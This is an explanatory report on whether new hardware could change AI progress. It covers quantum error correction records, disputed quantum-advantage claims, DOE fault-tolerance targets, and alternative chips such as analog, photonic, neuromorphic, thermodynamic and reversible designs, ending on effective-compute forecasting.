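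Quantum computers would produce few training examples at first. If one accurate calculation took a day, a single machine would produce 365 examples a year, far too few to train a general model of chemistry from scratch. Researchers would have to train the model mainly on faster classical calculations and use the quantum computer for the molecules where those calculations are least reliable.

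## How capable are quantum computers today, and when might they be large enough to matter for AI?

The most accurate quantum computers of late 2026 have about a hundred physical qubits. They can preserve a single logical qubit extremely well and run circuits containing a few hundred of the operations that make quantum computing hard to simulate on classical computers. The learning algorithms with proven advantages on ordinary data need much longer computations, which are possible only with error correction.

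### How error correction works

A classical program can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. The vote fails only when at least two copies flip, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time if each copy has a 1 percent chance of flipping. With five copies, the failure rate falls to 0.001 percent.

A quantum computer cannot copy or inspect an unknown state in this way, so it can instead spread the amplitudes of 0 and 1 across the three-qubit readings 000 and 111 and measure only whether neighbouring qubits agree. If the first two disagree and the last two agree, the first qubit has probably flipped. The measurement reveals the error but not the stored value. Practical codes add a second set of checks for errors that reverse an amplitude's sign. Extra qubits repeat these checks in every cycle, and a classical program called a decoder works out which errors most likely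 occurred.

The code distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored value without any check noticing. A code of distance 3 can correct one error, distance 5 two and distance 7 three. Larger codes need more qubits and more operations, each of which can fail, so they help only if the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold, *p*ₜₕ. Below it, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

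(*p*/*p*ₜₕ)^((*d*+1)/2).

Each increase of two in the distance therefore divides the logical error rate by *p*ₜₕ/*p*, called the suppression factor. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, each step only halves the logical error rate. If it is a twelfth of the threshold, three steps divide the logical error rate by more than 1,700.

### The Helios memory record

In October 2026, Quantinuum reported the lowest logical memory error so far, on a machine called Helios. Its 98 qubits are barium ions, which electric fields move so that any two can interact directly. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored a logical qubit for 20 cycles at a time and counted how often its value came out wrong.

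| Distance | Qubits holding the data | Total with check qubits | Runs | Failed runs | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The suppression factor is about 12. The last row is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be from 3 to 9 per million. Part of the improvement came from dealing with leakage, in which an ion enters one of six energy levels that represent neither 0 nor 1 and then spoils later operations. The team used laser pulses to push leaked ions back, which reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

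Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Google's Willow, a 105-qubit superconducting chip, had 772 errors per million cycles in comparable tests. Helios is therefore about 150 times more reliable per cycle, but its cycles take several milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on Willow.

Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits on a future machine of its own type and about 900,000 on a competing superconducting machine. The estimate for its own machine assumes an error rate of one in a trillion. Starting from the Helios record, a suppression factor of 12 would come close to that rate at distance 19, where each logical qubit needs 271 data qubits. A hundred logical qubits would then need about 27,000 data qubits, and separate check qubits would roughly double the total. The suppression factor would have to stay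 at 12 for six more steps up in distance, but kinds of error that are too rare to matter today could prevent that.

### Why computing is harder than storing

In a memory experiment, the logical qubit only has to keep its state. To compute with it, the machine must also perform gates on encoded qubits without spreading errors. Some gates, called Clifford gates, are fairly easy to protect. In the code used on Helios, the machine applies the same physical gate to every qubit in a block, or to matching pairs in two blocks, so one error cannot spread to other qubits in the same block.

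Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of two-qubit Clifford operations. They measured 95 errors per 100,000 operations without encoding, 70 at distance 3 and 7 at distance 5. The distance-5 rate is about 14 times the record for memory, but that record was set with a larger code. At the same distance, the error rate per operation is only about twice the memory error rate per cycle. The team could not test two logical qubits at distance 7 because the test would need 146 physical qubits.

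A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, regardless of how many qubits the circuit has. A quantum computer therefore needs at least one other kind of gate to be useful. The usual choice is the T gate, which rotates the amplitude of 1 by 45 degrees relative to that of 0. For each T gate, the machine typically prepares a "magic state", checks its quality and uses it up to perform the gate. A measurement during this process determines which correction comes next, so the decoder has to keep pace with the machine.

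The Helios team has not yet shown that larger codes improve the preparation of magic states. It decoded all its results after the experiments, but timing tests with the recorded data suggest that several decoders, including two neural networks, could work fast enough. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether errors stay as low in more complex operations (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

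A denser code can save qubits but is somewhat less reliable. In September, Quantinuum used one that stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports about 9 errors per million cycles after discarding the least trustworthy 0.4 percent of runs, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 52.

### The 2028 target

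The US Department of Energy wants companies to demonstrate fault-tolerant computers with logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds" in 2028. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* describes a planned fund of $215 million, most of it for machines that reach at least 100 logical qubits, with bonuses at 150 and 200. An earlier request for information had set the minimum at 150 to 250 logical qubits, according to Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Energy Issues RFI for 2028 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer*. The request also called for at least 100,000 "hard" operations, such as T gates, and a logical error rate of 10⁻⁸.

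The best two-qubit logical operations on Helios fail 7,000 times as often as that. Each step up in code distance cuts their measured error rate by a factor of about 9, so four more steps, to distance 13, would close the gap. Each logical qubit would then take 253 physical qubits, and a hundred would take about 25,000. The measured factor is uncertain, and if it is really 5, the machine would need distance 17 and about 43,000 qubits. Either way, a machine of this design would need hundreds of times as many qubits as Helios within about two years, plus the hardware for magic states.

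IBM measures its distance from the target differently. In November, IBM (2026) said that it had run up to 70 logical qubits with 438 hard operations, and that the field needed roughly 230 times as many of these operations. The research papers list 468 of them (T gates) for that circuit, which makes the gap about 214-fold. But these logical qubits are much less protected than the ones on Helios. IBM used 97 physical qubits for all 70, while Helios used 73 for one. With so little redundancy, the machine can detect many errors but not correct them, so the experimenters discard every run in which a check detects an error.

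### The IBM and University of Chicago advantage claim

The 70-qubit circuit was also the basis of the year's most prominent claim of quantum advantage. On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it and researchers at the University of Chicago had taken about 15 minutes to perform a computation beyond the practical reach of classical computers. IBM's research director, Jay Gambetta, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

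The task was to draw random samples from a circuit's output. Such sampling has no practical use, and when it is too hard for classical computers to do, they usually cannot check it directly either. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, describe a way around this, with figures from the second version of the experiment:

1. They build a circuit of 2,336 two-qubit gates on 64 qubits, using only Clifford gates. A classical computer can work out the state that this circuit should produce.
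2. Twelve more qubits check for errors. The experimenters keep only runs in which no check fires, about one in 2,600.
3. They measure the fidelity of those runs, which is 1 if the state is perfect and close to 0 if it is wrong. The result was 0.38.
4. They add 314 T gates, which make the circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where these gates do not affect the checks. On IBM's chip, a T gate is just a change in the timing of later control signals, so it adds no noise.
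5. They calculate that adding the T gates can lower the fidelity by only about 0.01. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the final state has a fidelity of at least 0.349.

The original circuit from July had 70 qubits in a line, 2,415 two-qubit gates in 70 layers and 468 T gates. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the exact probability of all 2,051 samples that IBM had published. A normal simulation follows all the qubits through time and needs 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. The researchers instead started at one end of the line and worked along it, tracking how each qubit's whole history was linked to its neighbour's. Each qubit shares a gate with the next one in only half of the 70 layers, so the largest table had 2³⁵ entries and took up 256 gigabytes, which fits on eight GPUs. The calculation took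 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs, and the number of T gates did not affect how much computing it needed.

Computing the probabilities of existing samples is slightly different from producing new ones. Manabe and colleagues estimated that the same 256 GPUs could match the hardware's workload, at its imperfect fidelity, in 10.6 minutes. The probabilities they calculated were consistent with the fidelity IBM had reported, which supported part of IBM's claim, but the task was easier for classical computers than IBM had thought.

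IBM and Chicago responded by joining the ends of the line into a ring, which leaves no end to start from. This ring is the 64-qubit circuit described above, which produced 1,389 accepted samples in 870 seconds. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues produced the same number in 864 seconds on just eight GPUs (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). Their samples were also better, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. They also reproduced an earlier 70-qubit IBM experiment, which had no internal T gates, in less time than the hardware took.

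The verification method made the ring circuit easier to simulate. A T gate has the same effect on a check as one particular kind of error, so the experimenters can put T gates only where the checks would miss that error. The checks take place at the end of the circuit, and each one covers errors on more qubits the further back it is traced through the layers. Near the start, the checks cover almost everything, which leaves hardly any places for T gates. In the ring circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers, and only one was in the first 50.

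A T gate near the end can affect only the few qubits that the remaining gates connect to it. The classical program can therefore treat most of the circuit as Clifford gates. When Qiu and colleagues moved 36 of the T gates into the first half, ignoring the checks, the largest table in their calculation became about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times bigger.

Within a week of this result, the experimenters posted a third circuit with 35 T gates in its first 35 layers. The best classical method Qiu and colleagues found would need a table with 2⁶¹ entries, about 18 exabytes, far beyond their hardware. But this circuit has seven checks instead of twelve, and its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues stress that the conflict between verification and difficulty is not a general law, and that a different classical method might still succeed.

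IBM's claim therefore failed for the first two circuits and now depends on the third, which has a much weaker guarantee. Classical computers have also competed strongly with other candidates. Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers*, a public table of results, lists a 70-qubit physics calculation that took 4,410 seconds on an IBM processor and 1,890 seconds on a laptop. The answers were 0.673 and 0.614, but neither has an error bar, so the table doesn't show which is more accurate. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes two further claims from July, one by Algorithmiq and one by a group that includes the Japanese research institute RIKEN. Both involve simulating quantum systems, which is closer to a useful application than random sampling is.

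### How fast are logical operations?

The ring experiment allows a rough estimate of speed. To get 1,389 accepted samples, the processor must have made about 3.6 million runs, or 4,200 a second. Only 1.6 runs a second passed the checks, and together these contained about 3,700 two-qubit gates per second. A GPU for AI performs around 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, about 270 billion times as many.

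This comparison overstates the quantum computer's performance on ordinary arithmetic, because it would need hundreds of gates to multiply two 16-bit numbers, and understates its performance on simulating quantum systems, because one gate can change an enormous number of amplitudes together. A fair comparison has to use the time each machine takes to finish the same task. On the ring circuit, the IBM processor was about as fast as eight GPUs.

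Speed also varies greatly between types of quantum computer. The newest version of IBM's Nighthawk chip can produce up to 100,000 samples a second, according to IBM (2026), though without full error correction. If a future superconducting machine took 10 microseconds for each hard operation and a trapped-ion machine took 10 milliseconds, a program with 100,000 hard operations in sequence would take one second on the first and about 17 minutes on the second. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) proposes that developers report both the size of the circuits a machine can run and its speed on circuits of the same shape, which would make trade-offs between size and speed visible.

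### Roadmaps and forecasts

Several companies aim to have large fault-tolerant machines by 2029. Quantinuum expects its Apollo computer by then. IBM plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing and to build its first large-scale machine by 2029, according to CNA's *IBM, AMD, Oak Ridge National Laboratory launch quantum error correction platform*. IBM's published design, Starling, would run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits.

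IBM has met some of its nearer-term targets. In November 2025, it planned for its Nighthawk chip to support 7,500 gates in 2026 and 10,000 by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 'Quantum Nighthawk' 120-qubit processor and software stack*. A year later, IBM said the chip had passed 7,500 and announced a 520-qubit successor designed for 10,000. These gates run on physical qubits, so meeting the targets is good evidence of steady engineering but does not show that magic states and fast decoding will work together on thousands of qubits.

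Independent forecasts have been more cautious. In 2020, Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated trends in qubit numbers and error rates for superconducting machines. They estimated a less than 5 percent chance of a proof of concept for fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and a less than 5 percent chance of a machine that could factor a 2,048-bit number before 2039. The first forecast looks reasonable, since Google had shown error-corrected memory by then but not a full fault-tolerant computation. The second is now less reliable, because trapped-ion machines have improved quickly and factoring needs far fewer qubits than researchers thought in 2020.

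In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025, Gidney used the same hardware assumptions and lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. The savings came from more compact arithmetic, denser storage for idle qubits and magic states that take fewer resources to prepare. Better methods alone cut the estimated number of qubits twentyfold in six years, so forecasts based only on hardware trends will tend to be too late.

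Experts now seem to expect faster progress. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani survey specialists every year for the Global Risk Institute in Toronto. In 2025, the average estimated chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years was between 28 and 49 percent, depending on how one interprets respondents' ranges. In 2024, it was between 19 and 34 percent. These forecasts are only indirect evidence about AI because they concern code-breaking, which has an exact and well-studied algorithm.

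### What the learning algorithms would need

Quantum oracle sketching, the method that processes film reviews without storing them, needs fewer than 60 logical qubits. That is within the Energy Department's target for 2028, but the number of operations is a much greater obstacle. If each review took, say, 100 hard operations to process, one pass through 50,000 reviews would take 5 million.

| Machine or task | Logical qubits | Operations in one run |
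|---|---|---|
| IBM and Chicago's first circuit, with error detection only | 70 | 468 T gates |
| Energy Department target for 2028 | 100 | 100,000 hard operations |
| One pass through 50,000 reviews | Under 60 | 5 million hard operations |
| IBM's Starling, planned for 2029 | 200 | 100 million gates |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit number | About 1,400 | Several billion hard operations |

One pass would therefore be 50 times larger than the 2028 target allows, but it might fit on Starling. The whole task could take up to 100 million passes, spread over many runs. At 10 microseconds per hard operation, each review would take a millisecond, and all 100 million passes would take about 160 years. The number of passes may be a large overestimate, and running operations in parallel would shorten the time. Even so, a machine with enough logical qubits could still be thousands of times too slow to be useful.

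Learning from quantum states needs a much less capable computer. The experiments on Google's Sycamore chip used 40 physical qubits, shallow circuits and no error correction. Helios has enough qubits to compare two copies of a 49-qubit state, but it still lacks a suitable quantum sensor, and progress in logical qubits does not provide one. The generative models with a proven advantage could also run on machines not much larger than today's, but they still lack a useful dataset.

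The most likely early benefit is accurate training data for scientific AI models. The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems* lists the problems the Energy Department chose in October 2026 for judging the first fault-tolerant machines. Seven are in chemistry, materials and subatomic physics, and the eighth is solving linear systems and differential equations. None is a machine-learning task. One suggested test is to find the lowest energy of a Fermi–Hubbard model on a grid too large for classical methods.

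If companies meet their targets, the first such results could arrive around 2028 or 2029. The number of results would depend on the machines' speed as well as their size. If one training example requires 10,000 runs of a program with 100,000 hard operations, a machine that takes 10 microseconds per operation could produce about eight examples a day. A machine that takes 10 milliseconds per operation would need 116 days for each example.

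## What would a different kind of conventional chip change?

AI could move to new hardware without using qubits. Chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves already train leading language models, and research groups are building processors that compute with analog currents, light, spikes or random noise. Many of these designs could make arithmetic more efficient. Whether that would help depends on the task, because a GPU generating text spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

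### Arithmetic, memory and links

AI hardware has to multiply large matrices, move weights from memory to the arithmetic units, and pass results between chips when a model is too big for one. During training and when processing a prompt, a chip handles many tokens together, so it can use each weight many times after fetching it. When the model generates an answer, it produces one token at a time, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for each token.

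NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, with memory that delivers 19.2 terabytes a second. Suppose this GPU runs a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights for a single user. For each token:

- Reading 100 gigabytes of weights takes 5.2 milliseconds.
- One multiplication and one addition per weight make 200 billion operations, which take 0.011 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Infinitely fast arithmetic would speed up the answer by at most 0.2 percent, while doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed.

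Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each fetched weight in more calculations. In this example, reading and arithmetic would take equally long with about 456 users. But each conversation also needs its own store of intermediate results, called the key-value cache. At one gigabyte each, 456 caches would not fit in the GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the part of the calculation that reads these caches stays limited by memory however many users there are.

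The imbalance has been growing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 62 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, but memory bandwidth rose only 23 percent a year. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the price per gigabyte of the fast memory GPUs use rose by about 35 percent from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper. They add that chips generating text together exchange many small messages, so delays on the links between them matter more than how much data the links can carry.

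### Where the gains came from

NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, calculates that the speed of a single GPU at running neural networks rose about 5,000-fold in 12 years. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, divides the gain like this:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 |
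| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon in one GPU | 2 |

Shorter numbers help so much because multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. The second factor comes from spreading each instruction's energy overhead over more operations. In a lecture transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that fetching an instruction and its inputs once took 20 times as much energy as the single multiplication and addition it performed. A matrix instruction starts so many operations that this overhead is now about 11 percent.

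Some of these gains can't continue for long. Numbers stored in 4 bits can be halved in length only twice more before reaching 1 bit. Dally thinks clever coding can go further and sees room for "a bunch of doublings", but he accepts that the easy ones are gone and expects smaller transistors to help less and less. Without the gain from shorter numbers, the 5,000-fold gain becomes about 156-fold, or 52 percent a year.

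Del Sozzo and colleagues object to counting a switch to shorter numbers as hardware progress, because a 4-bit chip can't do everything a 16-bit chip can. Using 16-bit arithmetic, they found that performance per watt rose 55 percent a year for NVIDIA's best GPUs and performance per dollar rose 41 percent a year for all its data-centre GPUs. Their series uses 32-bit speeds for GPUs made before 2016, so it still includes one switch to shorter numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives less credit to operations on shorter numbers. It found that performance per dollar across all the main makers rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Almost all of that rise came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

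Specialised chips look much cheaper than GPUs for the same performance, but part of the difference is NVIDIA's profit. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the older H100. The ratio was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.9 for Google's TPU v6e. Epoch AI uses the price that customers pay NVIDIA but the cost at which Google and Amazon obtain their own chips, so an outside customer would not get the whole saving.

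In 2026, Google introduced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and for running models (TPU 8i). Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, and that the 8i delivers 80 percent more performance per dollar. According to All About Circuits, Google puts the improvement in training performance per dollar at 2.7 times. NVIDIA projects that its newest system will train a large model with a quarter as many GPUs as the previous generation needs, though each GPU is more powerful. These are the makers' own comparisons, on tasks they chose.

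Leading developers already use these alternatives. Google has run its Gemini models on TPUs for years, and TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* reports a five-gigawatt agreement for Anthropic to train and run its Claude models on Trainium. But many other customers stay with NVIDIA because of its software. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU slightly outperformed NVIDIA's at 16-bit arithmetic in 2025, but that this didn't shift the market, partly because NVIDIA's programming tools are better. A chip that works on unfamiliar physical principles would need a much larger advantage to win customers.

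### Designs that bring memory closer

The most direct way to speed up text generation is to improve the memory. One option is to keep data in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor, to hold the caches of reasoning models. Holding the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier example in SRAM would take about 260 such chips. Ma and Patterson recount that the startups Cerebras and Groq tried to rely on SRAM alone, but language models became too large for it and both companies had to add external memory.

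NVIDIA now offers racks of SRAM-heavy Groq chips to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, and projects up to 35 times the output per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that, during generation, a watt used for memory bandwidth produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

Ma and Patterson also recommend stacking flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory cards. A stack could hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a current stack of GPU memory, and deliver data just as fast. Flash takes longer to respond and wears out after many rewrites, so it would suit the fixed weights of a finished model but not training, which constantly changes the weights. Placing processors right next to the memory, another of their suggestions, would provide two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. These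 changes could make AI much cheaper to run but would help training less, since arithmetic is more often the limit there.

### Analog in-memory computing

No developer is known to have trained a large language model on an analog, photonic, neuromorphic or thermodynamic chip. Analog in-memory chips multiply where they store the weights, so the weights never have to move.

Each cell in a grid holds a weight as an electrical conductance, and the chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance. If two cells with conductances of 3 and 2 units receive voltages of 1 and 4, currents of 3 and 8 flow into a shared wire and add up to 11. This sum, 3 × 1 + 2 × 4, is one piece of a matrix multiplication. A large grid computes many such sums at the same time.

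The rest of the computer is digital, so converters have to turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, name coarse converters, noise and the limited number of conductance levels in each cell as the main sources of error. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) tested language models with the errors that two kinds of memory cell have one day after programming. Unmodified models mostly did little better than guessing. With corrections, two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, came within 4 percentage points of their normal accuracy, but smaller models lost more. These accuracy results don't establish a gain in speed or energy efficiency.

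Size is another constraint, because every weight needs its own place on the chip. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analog design based on flash memory that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3 405B would cover about 84,000 square millimetres, roughly a hundred times the area of an H100 chip. The grid also helps less with attention, where both sets of numbers being multiplied change from one text to the next. If multiplications by fixed weights used 80 percent of a system's energy, eliminating that energy use would reduce the total only fivefold.

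Training is harder still. Gradient descent changes each weight by a tiny amount, and a cell with a limited number of levels can't store a change smaller than the gap between levels. Li and colleagues save up small changes until they are large enough to store. They also start with Llama models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained digitally, and train only a small adapter, leaving the original weights unchanged.

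### Light

A photonic chip represents numbers as properties of light, such as phase, the position of a wave's crests. When two beams meet, the brightness of the combined light depends on their phases, so the chip can multiply numbers as the light passes through. Detectors then turn the brightness into an electrical signal.

*A 262 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic AI Accelerator* (2025) reports a chip that can do 262 trillion operations a second, about 24 times as many as earlier optical chips of its type. Rubin does about 67 times as many as the new chip at 8-bit precision. The optical chip identified 92 percent of handwritten digits correctly, while simple digital networks identify more than 98 percent. A newer design, in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026), can also multiply two sets of changing numbers, as attention requires. Its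 designers tested it on medical images and on generating content with a transformer. They had to train the networks with the chip's measured imperfections included so that the networks would work despite them.

Light is difficult to store, so the weights remain in electronic memory and the chip has to convert them into optical signals. In the single-user example, reading the weights from memory would still take 5.2 milliseconds. Optical arithmetic could help more with training, if it became precise enough. For now, light is more useful for connecting chips. Google's training system, for example, uses optical switches to route data around broken hardware.

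### Spikes and noise

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They keep memory and computation together, and their artificial neurons send signals, called spikes, only when their activity reaches a certain level. If most neurons are quiet most of the time, the chip can save a lot of energy.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip. Their preliminary results show up to three times the output of transformers on a small, low-power GPU, for half the energy. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a tenfold energy saving and four times the output for a system of several Loihi 2 chips. That system stores each weight as −1, 0 or 1, which turns multiplication into adding, subtracting or skipping. Some of the gain may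 come from such changes to the model, which could also help on a digital chip. An advantage over a small GPU serving a small model is also weak evidence about performance in a data centre, where GPUs use each weight they fetch to serve hundreds of users.

Thermodynamic chips use heat, which makes the voltages in a circuit jitter at random. Engineers design the circuit so that useful outputs have low energy. The probability of a state is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is its energy, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. A state whose energy is 2.2*kT* below another's comes up nine times as often. Drawing a random sample only requires letting the circuit settle and reading the result. This suits diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

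*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) credits hardware by Jelinčič and colleagues with using 10,000 times less energy on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothes. It adds that this hardware can't scale beyond simple data without a new architecture, because complex images require connections between distant parts of the circuit. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives limits on the trade-off between speed, energy and accuracy, and still describes the expected gain in efficiency as a hypothesis. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) still does the training on a digital computer, then transfers the resulting settings to the thermodynamic one.

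### How much further silicon can go

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat when it loses information. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the example of addition. The answer 4 could have come from 2 + 2 or from 1 + 3, so a computer that keeps only the answer has lost information. The minimum heat is *kT* ln 2 for each bit lost, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

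The practical minimum energy is much higher. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient conventional silicon could become. Reliable switching takes at least ten times the Landauer minimum, and even a simple 4-bit operation has to switch 30 or more transistors. The chip must also charge the wires between them, which takes energy in proportion to the wires' length and the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would save three quarters of this energy, but transistors become unreliable or leak current if the voltage is too low.

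Their central estimate is a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency kept rising by 55 percent a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach the central estimate around 2034. NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin GPUs come to 1.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, counting all the power the building uses. The central estimate is more than 300 times higher.

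Ho and colleagues left out analog chips, in-memory chips and reversible computing. Reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's minimum. In 1973, Charles Bennett pointed out that a computer could record its intermediate steps, copy the answer and then run backwards to clear the record without erasing anything. Reversible chips would save energy long before Landauer's minimum becomes a limit. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that ordinary chips use about a million times the minimum because they throw away the charge in a circuit at each step. A reversible circuit can recover most of that charge, but it needs extra wires and steps to undo its work.

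A chip that reuses energy also has to move charge slowly, because charging a circuit ten times more slowly wastes roughly a tenth as much energy. The London startup Vaire has built a test chip, Ice River, which Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares to a pendulum that partly keeps itself going. According to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*, the chip reduced power use by about 30 percent. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of reductions of up to 4,000-fold, and says Vaire hopes to have a competitive product by 2027 or 2028.

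Chips that save energy but run slower are a poor bargain if electricity is cheap. At the 2023 prices that Ho and colleagues used, an H100 cost $30,000 and consumed about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If reversible chips cost the same but ran at a tenth of the speed, a customer would need ten of them to match one H100, spending $270,000 more on chips to save at most $3,000 on electricity. Efficiency is worth much more when a data centre can't get more power, and Vahdat says that power is now a binding constraint, along with chip supply.

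### The hardware lottery

New chips could also change which research ideas succeed. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. Good ideas can look like failures for years because nobody can run them properly. Neural networks are a strong example. As Dally said in his lecture, researchers had gradient descent and backpropagation in the 1980s, but the AI boom began only after two GPUs trained an image-recognition network in 2012.

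The transformer, introduced in 2017, partly fits this account. The recurrent networks it replaced read a text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before, so a GPU couldn't spread the steps across its thousands of arithmetic units. A transformer processes all the words of a training text together, mostly through large matrix multiplications. NVIDIA released its first GPUs with dedicated matrix units also in 2017. Chips take years to develop, so NVIDIA can't have designed these units for transformers.

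But transformers suit GPUs poorly when they generate text, as the memory calculation shows. They also have a strength that doesn't depend on the chip, which is that they can look back at any earlier word. In his slides, Dally compares them with state-space models, which summarise everything they have read in a memory of fixed size. State-space models are faster and need less memory, but he rates them "bad" at long texts. Hardware probably determined which designs researchers could train at a large scale, and the ability to look back then helped the transformer win. Nobody knows how recurrent networks would have done if chipmakers had spent decades building processors for them.

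Chipmakers then build hardware for the model designs that have already succeeded, which makes it harder for designs with other needs to compete. Google, for example, sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory for the caches of today's reasoning models. Dally replied "Why would we want to?" when an audience member asked him whether there was a way to break the hardware lottery.

Someone could argue, much as Spiropulu and Neven do, that quantum learning methods are now where neural networks were in the 1980s, held back by a lack of suitable hardware. This is a good reason not to treat the poor results so far as final, but only a weak reason to expect that a better method exists. Suppose someone initially sees a 10 percent chance that there is a very useful quantum learning method. If researchers with good hardware would have had a four in five chance of finding it by now if it existed, their failure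 should reduce the estimate to about 2 percent. If today's hardware gave them only a one in five chance, the estimate should fall to about 8 percent. The hardware lottery can explain why the estimate should stay close to 10 percent, but it gives no reason to raise it above that.

The comparison between quantum models and early neural networks also favours the neural networks. By 1989, a neural network could already read handwritten postcodes on the computers of the time. When Bowles and colleagues tested quantum models on perfect simulated hardware, classical models still did better overall. Neural networks also needed faster machines to show what they could do. A quantum method's main advantage would be that it needs fewer steps, and theorists can sometimes prove that on paper. Shor, for example, found his factoring algorithm before anyone had a quantum computer to run it on.

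## How much does hardware move forecasts of advanced AI?

Most forecasts of advanced AI depend on how much computation developers will have and how well they will use it. Better hardware is only one source of growth, and spending and software have contributed more in recent years. A new kind of chip, quantum or conventional, therefore needs a very large advantage to bring advanced AI forward by even a year or two.

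### Effective compute

A developer's training compute is its spending multiplied by price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Software then determines how much ability that computation produces. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train. If new software needs only a tenth of the computation to reach a given level of ability, the developer might as well have ten times as much hardware. Effective compute includes this adjustment:

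effective compute = spending × price-performance × software efficiency.

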